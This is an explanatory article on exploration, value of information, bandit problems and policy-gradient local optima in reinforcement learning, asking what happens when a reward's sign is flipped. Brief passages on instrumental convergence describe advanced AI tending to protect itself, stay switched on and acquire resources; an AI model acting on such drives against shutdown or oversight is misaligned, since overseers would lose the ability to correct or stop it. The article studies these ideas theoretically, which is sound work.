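# Instrumental and Terminal Goals in AI: Exploration, Local Optima and Flipped Rewards

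## Goals, rewards and exploration: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning trains artificial intelligence (AI) systems by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores its behaviour with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system so that it repeats high-scoring behaviour more often. Such systems often try new strategies, sometimes because their designers add a reward for novelty and sometimes because doing so happens to raise the score. Suppose someone then reverses the sign of the reward, so that behaviour that used to earn points now loses them, as OpenAI did by accident while training the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Would the system still look for new strategies, or would it start to avoid them?

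An answer has to start with whether the system explores as a means to another goal or as an end in itself.

### Means and ends

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps reach another goal. An agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a person or a program. Here, an agent "wants" something if its choices aim at it, whether or not the agent has feelings.

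The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone wants chocolate, so they put their car keys in their pocket to drive to the supermarket. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, so they take the keys back out and order a chocolate pizza instead. Having the keys was an instrumental goal, which the person dropped once it no longer helped them get chocolate. They still wanted chocolate, so they found another way to get it.

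Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that a chess player who cares only about winning protects the queen only as far as that helps to win. The player's whole goal can be written as a short rule that does not include the queen: 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for every other position.

Behaviour alone often does not show whether the goal behind it is instrumental or terminal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant watching Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, the assistant would do better to look for healthier ice cream than to cook vegetables more often. Survival is similarly ambiguous. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) observes that humans seem to value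 their own survival partly for itself. An agent built not to value survival in this way would still, in many circumstances, have reason to stay in existence to achieve its other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a chess robot, which cannot play chess once someone switches it off.

Exploration can also be either instrumental or terminal. *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek, lists curiosity among the things that first served the spread of human genes and that humans now want for their own sake. The psychologists Wilson, Daw and Cohen likewise suggest that information-seeking is so basic to learning that it may have acquired a value of its own, through evolution or during a person's development. Neither proposal settles where curiosity came from, but they make it reasonable to ask whether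 something similar could happen in a machine.

Yudkowsky also gives the distinction a mathematical form, which shows what a reversal does to it. Let an agent assign a utility $U(o)$, a number for how good it is, to each possible outcome $o$. The agent then picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

In his example, the agent decides whether to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, and she survives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she does not. The expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so the agent gives her the drug. Penicillin has no utility of its own here. The agent values it only because it believes the drug makes her more likely to survive. If it came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, it would withhold the drug, even though its terminal goal would be the same.

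If we keep the beliefs the same but reverse the utilities, so that survival is worth −1 and death 0, the expected utilities become −0.9 for giving penicillin and −0.3 for withholding it. The agent therefore withholds the drug, and its instrumental goal has reversed along with its terminal goal. But both agents rely on the same probabilities, and either could choose badly if those were wrong. So finding things out may still be useful when the terminal goal is reversed, even though giving penicillin is not.

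### Reward, return and value

In reinforcement learning, a robot might learn to carry parcels through an office building. At each time step $t$, it is in a state $S_t$, which here means its location and whether it is holding a parcel. It takes an action $A_t$, such as moving left, then receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and enters a new state. Its policy, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. One attempt from start to finish is called an episode.

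Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It tries to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount rate. When $\gamma$ is 0, only the next reward matters, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost in full. Say the robot gets a reward of 1 when it delivers the parcel and 0 at every other moment, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A delivery on the tenth move gives a return of $0.9^9$, about 0.39. A delivery on the fourth move gives $0.9^3$, about 0.73, so the quicker route has the higher return even though the reward is the same.

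The value of a state is the return the system can expect from there if it follows its policy $\pi$:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Reward and value are different, though easy to confuse. The robot earns no reward for standing in the corridor outside the recipient's office, but if it will deliver the parcel two moves later, being there has a value of 0.9. That value comes from what the corridor leads to, which is why Marklund and colleagues match terminal goals to reward and instrumental goals to value. The match is slightly inexact, because value also includes the reward from the very next step. The instrumental part is what remains after subtracting that reward. If the office is locked permanently, the corridor's value falls to zero even though the reward rule hasn't changed, just as the car keys stopped being useful once the chocolate was gone.

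If every reward changes sign, every return under the robot's old policy changes sign too, and the corridor is now worth −0.9. But further training will change the policy. Under the new rule, the robot does best by never delivering anything, which earns it 0. It can do this equally well by staying in the post room or by wandering the building. Its best behaviour is not the reverse of what it was before, since it does not have to undo deliveries or hurry in the opposite direction.

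A trained system's terminal goal may not be the same as its reward. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek hold that the terminal value of a general AI with a reward function is to maximise that function. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* rejects this for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. It argues that a reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever inside the network recognises trash and moves towards it, producing a system that seeks trash but need not seek the reward signal. In a talk on reward in natural agents, de Font Reaulx traces the puzzle to people expecting reward to be both the signal that drives learning and what the agent is trying to achieve.

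The essay's reading seems closer to how most such training works, because the reward usually affects the network only through training updates. If so, flipping the reward's sign changes which behaviour further training strengthens, and the system's aims can change only through that training. The flip has no effect on a finished policy that no longer learns. But if an agent consults an explicit reward function whenever it plans, flipping that function's sign alters its choices at once.

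### Exploration and the local optimum

Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best on present knowledge, while exploration means choosing an action for the information it brings, even if that means less immediate reward. Suppose the parcel robot knows one route, up the stairs, which takes ten moves. Every small variation, such as a wider turn on the landing or a detour around the plant, makes it longer. An untried passage on the other side of the post room leads to a lift, which would shorten the delivery to four moves. The stairs are a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves although a quite different strategy is better. A robot that only exploits will keep taking the stairs indefinitely. Trying the passage is risky because, for all the robot knows, it ends at a locked door and the attempt will earn nothing.

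The question of reversal depends greatly on what does the exploring. In across-episode exploration, the training algorithm does it by varying what the system does from one training attempt to the next. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) gives an example in which a policy chooses the settings for a series of scientific experiments. During training, the algorithm adds random perturbations to the policy's choices, because too little exploration can leave the search stuck in a local optimum. A reasonable schedule starts with large perturbations and gradually shrinks them. The perturbations are used only to generate training data, and the final policy is deterministic.

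This kind of noise has no preferred direction and the experimenter sets its size, so multiplying the rewards by −1 changes neither. *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (2017) describes a method that adds noise to the network's weights and adjusts the amount during training. With this method, the reward influences how much the system explores, so reversing the reward could change that.

In within-episode exploration, by contrast, the trained policy itself gathers information during an attempt and then uses it. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes such a system for problems where one of several options, or "arms", is best. At every step, a network scores the available actions, including "stop testing", and the system takes the one with the highest score. Once it stops testing, a second network predicts the best arm, and the system pulls that arm for the rest of the episode.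 The system adds no randomness to its choices, so a policy can explore deterministically, even though exploration in training often involves randomness.

The experiment-choosing policy from 2021 does both. Its designers remove the random perturbations when training ends, but the policy still picks informative experiments because that is its task.

Language models can explore within an attempt too. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes ORBIT, a training method in which a model tries the same problem several times and can read a record of its earlier tries. In one maze, the model fails twice, notes where it got stuck, and reaches the goal by a new route on the third try. A single transcript is weak evidence, but the researchers also counted the new states visited after failures, and the model trained with ORBIT visited more of them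 than a version trained on single episodes. They call each run through the maze an episode, so "within-episode" here has to mean within the whole series of runs. The term still applies because the network's weights stay fixed between runs, and the model changes course because of what it has read in the record.

### Where a tendency to explore can sit

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, printed in 2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts those tendencies. Bostrom stated the general idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because those goals raise the chances of success across a wide range of terminal goals and situations.

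Exploration plausibly belongs on that list. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro included a drive towards creativity, meaning the development of new concepts, algorithms and devices. Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information as a means, though he notes that information can be useless or take more resources to get than it is worth. These are informal arguments about very capable agents, though later theorems on power-seeking made part of the reasoning precise. They also cover only exploration that comes from the agent's planning. A tendency to explore can also come from an exploration bonus or a learned habit, and later sections test each of these against a flipped reward.

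When an agent explores as part of planning, it uses a model of the world to work out that learning more would help it choose better. This exploration is instrumental in the strict sense, so it should stop when nothing useful remains to learn, or when learning more would hinder the agent's goal more than help it. If the goal is reversed, the agent makes the same calculation with the new goal and investigates whatever would help achieve it.

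An exploration bonus is an extra reward or training term that encourages novelty, uncertainty or randomness. The total is the task reward, which scores the task itself, plus the bonus multiplied by a weight. *Noisy Networks for Exploration* criticized reward bonuses because the experimenter has to choose the measure of novelty and its weight, when it would be better for the system to learn them. The separation between task reward and bonus matters for flipped rewards because an error can reverse the task reward alone or both together. In training, a bonus makes exploration an end in itself, so the parcel robot would receive it for entering a new passage even if every passage were a dead end.

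Exploration becomes a learned habit when it has led to reward during training and has therefore been reinforced. The policy may then explore in suitable situations without calculating the value of information. *Learning to Explore* (2026) trained agents to do this on tasks that included operating a computer desktop. Exploration rose early in training and then settled, which the paper interprets as the agents learning to explore only when needed. But when the training method compared exploratory actions directly with actions that carried out the task, it came to undervalue the exploratory ones, and both exploration and task performance rose and then collapsed. A habit like this can outlast the reason for it while the weights stay fixed, but continued training can gradually remove it, even if the sign of the reward doesn't change.

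Three different causes of exploration can produce the same behavior. A parcel robot may turn into an untried passage because it has estimated that a shorter route is worth looking for, because it earns points for visiting new places, or because turning into new passages worked well in other buildings. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to change the robot's situation, for example by giving it a complete and reliable map. The robot looking for a shorter route would no longer have a reason to explore, while the robot that earns points for new places would still collect them for every unfamiliar passage. The robot acting from habit might explore or not, depending on whether its training ever included a map.

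## Why an agent with any goal can gain by exploring

The case for exploration as an instrumental goal starts from a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 in "On the Principle of Total Evidence". According to the theorem, an agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses, as long as it will use what it learns. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) lists similar earlier results in an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage, whose decision theory Good used.

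### What free information is worth

The penicillin decision shows how the theorem works. The sister's chance of survival was 0.9 with the drug and 0.3 without it. Suppose the drug's whole risk comes from an allergy, so that the one patient in ten who has it dies if given penicillin, and everyone else given the drug recovers. Without further information, the agent should still give her the drug. With a free and reliable allergy test, the agent can give her the drug only if she isn't allergic. Each cell below shows the probability of a test result multiplied by her chance of survival.

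| | Allergic | Not allergic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Withhold it | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Better choice in each column | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The test lets the agent choose the better cell in each column instead of having to choose a whole row, and those cells always add up to at least as much as any single row.

Good's proof is the same argument in general form. The agent chooses among acts $A_j$ and is unsure which of several hypotheses $H_i$ is true. Act $A_j$ has utility $u_{ij}$ if $H_i$ is true, and the observation has possible results $E_k$. Define

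$$f(j,k) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

This is the entry in row $j$ and column $k$ of the table. An agent that chooses at once gets the best row total, $\max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$. An agent that looks first will see result $E_k$ with probability $P(E_k)$, update its beliefs to $P(H_i \mid E_k)$ and then take the best act. By Bayes's rule, $P(E_k)\,P(H_i \mid E_k)$ equals $P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)$, so its expected utility is $\sum_k \max_j f(j,k)$. The theorem is the inequality

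$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

The inequality holds because the largest entry in each column is at least as large as the entry in any given row. The two sides are equal only if one act is best after every possible result.

The proof holds whatever the utilities measure, whether deliveries or deaths, and reversing all their signs leaves the inequality true. An agent with a particular goal may still gain nothing from a particular fact. For example, once its reward has changed sign, the parcel robot can do no better than earn 0 in the post room, so it gains nothing from a map of the building, even a free one.

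Good's agent makes only one decision. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves that, for an agent that makes a series of decisions, access to more of its past observations likewise cannot lower the value it expects from acting well.

### When the theorem fails

The theorem is clearly false without its conditions, as Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. The observation has to be free, and it must not change the world or the available acts. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry for Abbott. Costello lights the match to make sure it is dry, so Abbott can no longer use it.

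The agent must also expect to reason well afterwards. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who is sure that a worm in his brain will soon make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He also imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst act. Neither has a reason to want the experiment. The agent must also be able to ignore the result. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers agents that use a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst case. Free information can leave such an agent worse off if it must act on whatever signal it gets.

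Exploring can also teach an agent less when other people anticipate how it will use the result. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) models a seller who could try a high price to learn what a repeat customer is willing to pay. The customer knows that accepting would lead to high prices later, so he often refuses a price he would otherwise have paid. The seller then usually does best to charge a price that reveals nothing about what the customer is willing to pay.

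Finally, the theorem depends on how the agent rates its acts. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter has put a million dollars in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. A second, open box holds a thousand dollars. An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Skyrms supposes that the experimenter first offers a free look inside the closed box. The agent would refuse, because after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. Savage's theory avoids this because the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act.

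Good's theorem also takes the agent's goals as settled. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a companion result for agents still unsure of their values. Under fairly broad conditions, pausing to clarify its values raises such an agent's expected utility. One condition is that the agent does not already expect to rate an option higher or lower after thinking about it. In their example, an arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange until they work out that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

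### When a test has a price

An agent usually gives up some reward to explore, so exploring is worthwhile only if the information is worth more than that reward. For example, an agent might face a gambling machine with two arms, each of which pays either 1 or 0 when pulled. The agent knows that one arm pays 1 with probability 0.6. The other arm pays 1 with an unknown probability $p$, and the agent starts with a uniform prior, meaning that it considers every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. It therefore expects an average of 0.5 from the unknown arm, and would choose the known arm if it cared only about the next pull.

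Suppose instead that the agent has $N$ pulls. It could try the unknown arm once and then commit to whichever arm looks better. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses, a uniform prior gives an expected chance of winning of $(w+1)/(w+l+2)$. That is 2/3 after one win and 1/3 after one loss, so the agent stays after a win and switches to the known arm after a loss. Both results are equally likely beforehand, so each later pull is worth on average

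$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.6 \approx 0.633$$

The plan yields an expected total of $0.5 + 0.633(N-1)$, against $0.6N$ for staying with the known arm. The exact difference is $(N-4)/30$. The plan's expected reward is 0.1 lower on the first pull and 1/30 higher on each later one, so the totals are equal at four pulls and the plan is better only with more.

| Number of pulls | Known arm only | Test once, then commit | Gain from the test |
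|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 63.2 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 600.0 | 633.2 | 33.2 |

The same test therefore loses 0.1 if the agent has one pull and gains 33.2 if it has 1,000, because a longer horizon gives it more chances to use what it learned. Exploring can add at most 0.08 per pull on average. An agent that knew $p$ from the start would use the unknown arm only when $p$ was above 0.6, and would average 0.68 per pull, compared with 0.6 from the known arm. A single test secures about two fifths of that gain. Reversing the payoffs changes these numbers but not the method, as a later section shows.

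### Beliefs as part of the state

Committing after one test is a crude plan. A better planner could still change its mind after the second pull, or the tenth. To find the best plan, we can treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state, which gives a Bayes-adaptive decision process. The parcel robot's state would then include its location, whether it is holding a parcel, and the probability it assigns to the untried passage leading to a lift. When it enters the passage, both its location and its beliefs change.

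In the two-armed example, the numbers of wins and losses on the unknown arm sum up everything the agent has learned. Let $V_n(w,l)$ be the most it can expect to earn with $n$ pulls left, and let $m = (w+1)/(w+l+2)$ be its current estimate for the unknown arm. Then $V_0 = 0$, and

$$V_n(w,l) = \max\big\{\,0.6\,n,\;\; m\,[1 + V_{n-1}(w+1,l)] + (1-m)\,V_{n-1}(w,l+1)\,\big\}$$

The first option is to use the known arm for all remaining pulls. Once the agent switches to that arm, it learns nothing more, so it has no reason to switch back. The second option is to pull the unknown arm, collect the payoff and continue with updated beliefs.

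With four pulls, the formula gives 2.433 for starting with the unknown arm and 2.4 for starting with the known one. Testing the unknown arm once and then committing to an arm also gives 2.4. The extra 0.033 comes from being able to leave the unknown arm if a win is followed by a loss. With three pulls or fewer, starting with the known arm is still better.

The formula contains no bonus for novelty, so the agent's exploration is purely instrumental. It pulls the unknown arm only because doing so is worth more in total, counting both the immediate payoff and the payoffs from better-informed choices later.

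AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends the idea to every environment that a computer program could simulate. It is a theoretical agent that starts with a prior over all these environments and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. *Emergent Exploration*, a blog post, gives an example of how such an agent explores without an exploration bonus. The agent is in state A, where every action gives a reward of 0. It believes that state B gives a reward of either 1 or −1 at every step, with equal probability. It can move to B to find out which, then stay if the reward is 1 or return to A if it is −1.

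The post gives the expected gain over $L$ steps as $0.5(L-1)$. This leaves out the −1 that the agent receives once when it discovers that B is bad. Including it gives $0.5(L-2)$. Either way, the gain grows with the horizon. The post adds that a network trained by trial and error could learn to explore like this. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has also discussed this possibility, which is covered in a later section.

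### Why exact planning is rarely possible

The formula for two arms works backwards from the last pull, a method known as dynamic programming. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) notes that this method solves Bayesian bandit problems exactly, but that the calculation is intractable in most cases. *Bandit theory part I* (2016) attributes the difficulty to the potentially huge number of states. A total of 100 pulls can produce 101 different tallies of wins and losses with one unknown arm, 176,851 with two, and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ with ten. The parcel robot has an even larger problem. If its building has 50 doors that may or may not be locked, there are about $10^{15}$ possible buildings, and a full belief assigns a probability to each. AIXI considers so many environments that no computer can run it exactly.

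The mathematician John Gittins published a shortcut for one class of problems in 1979. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain it as comparing each uncertain option with a certain one that is equally good. In their example, an agent can pay 1 to open each box but can keep the contents of only one. It has already opened a box containing 10. A second box contains 14 or nothing, with equal probability, and a third contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing.

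If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose the one that may contain 14, since that adds 1 on average and the other adds only 0.6. But because it can open both, it should start with the box that may contain 18 and open the other only if it doesn't find the 18. This plan is worth 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the reverse order.

The Gittins index gives the right order for opening the boxes without comparing whole plans. A box's index is the amount $G$ the agent would have to hold already for opening the box to break even on average. For the box that may contain 14, $\tfrac{1}{2}(14-G) = 1$, so $G$ is 12. For the box that may contain 18, $\tfrac{1}{5}(18-G) = 1$, so $G$ is 13. Both indices exceed the 10 the agent already has, so it opens the box with the higher index first.

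The index of a bandit arm is the guaranteed reward per pull that would make the agent indifferent between taking that reward and starting on the arm. *Gittens Index* (2019), a glossary entry, reproduces values from Gittins's paper for a discount rate of 0.75. At that rate, the weights on all future pulls add up to 4, so the agent has about as much at stake as in the four-pull example. An unknown arm with a uniform prior has an index of 0.6211, slightly above 0.6, so the agent should test it.

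The shortcut works because each arm's index does not depend on the other arms. It is no longer exact if pulling one arm reveals something about another, as when a robot finds one door locked and infers that the others may be locked too. Scully and Terenin note that Tor Lattimore called the problems it solves exactly the "miraculous case". They also show that the index is often a good approximation for other problems.

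### Stopping with the worse arm

An agent can follow the best possible plan and still keep playing the worse arm forever. If the earlier agent, with a discount rate of 0.75, tests the unknown arm and loses, the arm's index falls to 0.4256 and the agent switches to the known arm. It never switches back, because playing the known arm gives it no new information about the unknown one. Yet it still estimates a 16% chance that the unknown arm is better. If it wins once and then loses, the index is 0.5760 and it also leaves for good, although it now estimates that chance at 35%. Leaving is the right choice in both cases because the agent discounts the future so heavily that it expects to lose more reward than it gains from further testing.

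The economist Michael Rothschild found this problem, now known as incomplete learning, in 1974. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi recount in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010), he studied a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices without knowing how demand depends on price. Even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand.

Harrison and colleagues give an example of how learning can stop. A seller knows that a customer buys at price $p$ with probability either $1.4 - 0.9p$, which makes the best price about 0.78, or $0.8 - 0.3p$, which makes it about 1.33. At a price of 1, customers buy half the time under both rules, so the seller can't learn from sales at that price which rule is true. A seller who gives the second rule a probability of 2/3 and considers only the next sale will charge exactly 1. That price is wrong under either rule, but the seller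 will keep charging it because the results never change the seller's beliefs. In 1984 the economist Andrew McLennan showed that a seller who plans ahead can also end up at such a price.

In these models, learning stays incomplete largely because the agent discounts the future. McLennan's seller discounts future profits, and Harrison and colleagues call that discounting crucial to his result. For bandit problems, *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that the Gittins rule can leave learning incomplete when the agent discounts the future, but that a 1981 proof shows the rule leads to complete learning when the agent does not.

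AIXI can also stop exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how, using a simplified agent that considers far fewer environments. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never give a reward. With a discount rate of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth at least 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Trying again is then worth at most about 0.455 per step, so the agent gives up, even if the rewards would have begun at step 101.

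Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its position, in any computable environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the choice of prior can badly mislead AIXI. The paper's "dogmatic prior" gives a high probability to a world in which any departure from some fixed routine brings a reward of 0 for ever. A parcel robot with this prior would expect to receive no further reward if it took the untried passage.

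The robot cannot correct the belief by taking the stairs, because the feared world looks exactly like the normal one as long as the robot keeps to its routine. Rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the routine is worth more than 0.1 and the prior is set for that threshold. The feared world then keeps a probability of about 0.91, so leaving the routine has an expected value of at most 0.09, even if it would bring the maximum reward in every other world. AIXI therefore stays with the routine unless the routine's expected value falls to 0.1 or below. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that in a bandit problem, such a prior can keep AIXI on any arm with a nonzero expected reward.

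These agents are still doing the best they can by their own beliefs. Good's theorem compares expected utilities under those beliefs, so it doesn't help an agent whose badly wrong beliefs lead it to expect a test to be ruinous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding an exploration method such as Thompson sampling. The agent picks an environment at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Since the agent never rules out the true environment, it keeps picking it and eventually learns to act well there. But it no longer maximises expected reward by its own beliefs, so part of its exploration is no longer strictly instrumental.

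### Traps

Exploring enough to become optimal everywhere is also risky. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true environment offers no way to secure nearly maximal rewards forever, an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that cannot reach any means of destroying itself has lost much of its freedom to act.

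The proof first shows that such an agent has to keep trying every sequence of actions again and again. Suppose it tries some sequence 50 times and then stops. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen, but in which a 51st attempt would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that never made that attempt would fall permanently short there, so it would not be optimal in every computable environment. The same argument applies after any number of attempts.

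Suppose that one of these sequences has at least a 1% chance of being fatal each time, and that the agent keeps getting opportunities to try it. Its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most about 0.004%. The chance approaches zero as the number of attempts grows without limit.

Much reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that an agent can always return to any earlier state. That is usually true of a parcel robot that enters a dead end, but not of one that falls down a lift shaft. A fatal test breaks the same condition of Good's theorem as Costello's match, because it removes the choices that the information was supposed to improve. An agent that plans with sensible beliefs would take this loss into account and might decline the test, and Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI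 to stop exploring when the risk is too great. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

They propose a less ambitious agent, Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from this, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over control falls to zero. Its safety while exploring depends on the mentor knowing what to avoid.

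## How learners get stuck, and the incentives added to prevent it

The agents in the previous section explored because they had calculated what a test was worth. Most reinforcement learning systems never make that calculation. The usual training method, policy gradient, lets the system act, then makes an action more likely if it turned out better than average and less likely if it turned out worse. It can reinforce only actions the system has tried, and it doesn't reward an action for the information it reveals. A system trained this way may settle on the first tolerable strategy it finds, so designers often add an incentive to explore.

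### Waiting for a rare action

Suppose the parcel robot can leave the post room by the stairs or by the passage, and the passage is better. Its policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$, and it takes the passage with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

This S-shaped curve is a sigmoid, and its slope is $p(1-p)$. The passage's advantage $\Delta$ is the extra reward it brings over the stairs, so the expected reward is the stairs' reward plus $p\Delta$. Policy gradient changes $\theta$ at a rate equal to the slope of the expected reward, and $p$ changes with it:

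$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p(1-p)\Delta, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2\Delta$$

When $p$ is small, it grows at a rate of only about $p^2\Delta$. One factor of $p$ arises because the robot rarely takes the passage and so rarely finds out that it is better. The other arises because the sigmoid is almost flat near zero, so a change in $\theta$ barely alters $p$. Solving the equation gives the time needed to get from a starting probability $p_0$ to 0.5:

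$$T = \frac{1}{\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

| Starting probability of the better action | Time to reach 0.5, with $\Delta = 1$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 108 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 |

The length of a time unit depends on the learning rate. A robot that starts at 0.001 spends half of its 1,013 time units getting to 0.002. An agent that planned its actions to gain information might need only one trip through the passage to find the lift.

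The calculation also averages over every possible trip, while a real robot learns from a limited number. With $p$ at 0.001, the robot has a 37% chance of never entering the passage in 1,000 trips.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) studies policies that keep a separate score, or logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Each logit changes at a rate of $\pi(a)\,[r(a) - \bar r]$, the action's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. With two actions, both logits move, so $p$ rises twice as fast as in the derivation above and the times in the table halve.

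Mei and colleagues prove that training on exact averages eventually finds the best action. After $t$ steps, the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most $1/(c^2t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the best action has during training. If $c$ is 0.001, this bound is too loose to be useful until $t$ exceeds a million.

With three actions, the best one can fall further behind another before it catches up. In an example from the same paper, the rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Since the policy nearly always picks the worst action, both of the others earn more than its average reward. But the second-best action is five times as likely as the best, so its logit rises more than four times as fast and the policy comes to favor it. Training then needs more than 7,000 steps to escape this suboptimal policy. If the first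 two starting probabilities are swapped, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps.

The worst action helps keep the policy stuck on the second-best one. Mei and Osband (2026) explain in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that occasional bad results pull the average reward below the second-best action's 0.9, so that action looks better than average and training reinforces it further. When the best, second-best and worst actions have probabilities of 0.01, 0.96 and 0.03, the second-best action's logit rises about 18 times as fast as the best action's. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this a gravity well. In problems with many states, the escape can take exponentially long, as the title of *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) indicates. *Global Convergence of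 Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives the same intuitive reason for the slow escape as in the two-action case, which is that the best action's probability is close to zero.

Mei and Osband propose multiplying each action's contribution to the update by a weight

$$w(a) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{U(a)\,\ell(a)}{\eta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $U(a)$ is how far the action's reward exceeds the average, $\ell(a) = -\log \pi(a)$ is how surprising the action is, and $\eta$ is a constant. Rare good actions then count almost in full and rare bad ones hardly at all, so the worst action no longer props up the second-best. In the example above, the policy escapes much sooner.

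Their bound on the escape time grows only logarithmically with the ratio between the wrong action's probability and the best action's. But it is also inversely proportional to the total probability of all actions other than the wrong one, so a policy that is nearly certain of the wrong action may still change slowly. They also construct a case in which a policy that shares parameters between situations gets stuck permanently. However, a neural network recognising handwritten digits did recover faster from bad starts with their method.

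### Sparse and deceptive rewards

In these examples the better action is rewarded as soon as the system takes it, but often a reward comes only after a long series of correct choices. Suppose the way to the lift has $n$ forks, and one wrong turn ends the attempt with no reward. A robot that chooses at random succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$, which is about one in a thousand for 10 forks, one in a million for 20 and one in a billion for 30. Until the first success every attempt gets a reward of 0, even one that gets 19 forks out of 20 right, so none is better than average and the policy does not change.

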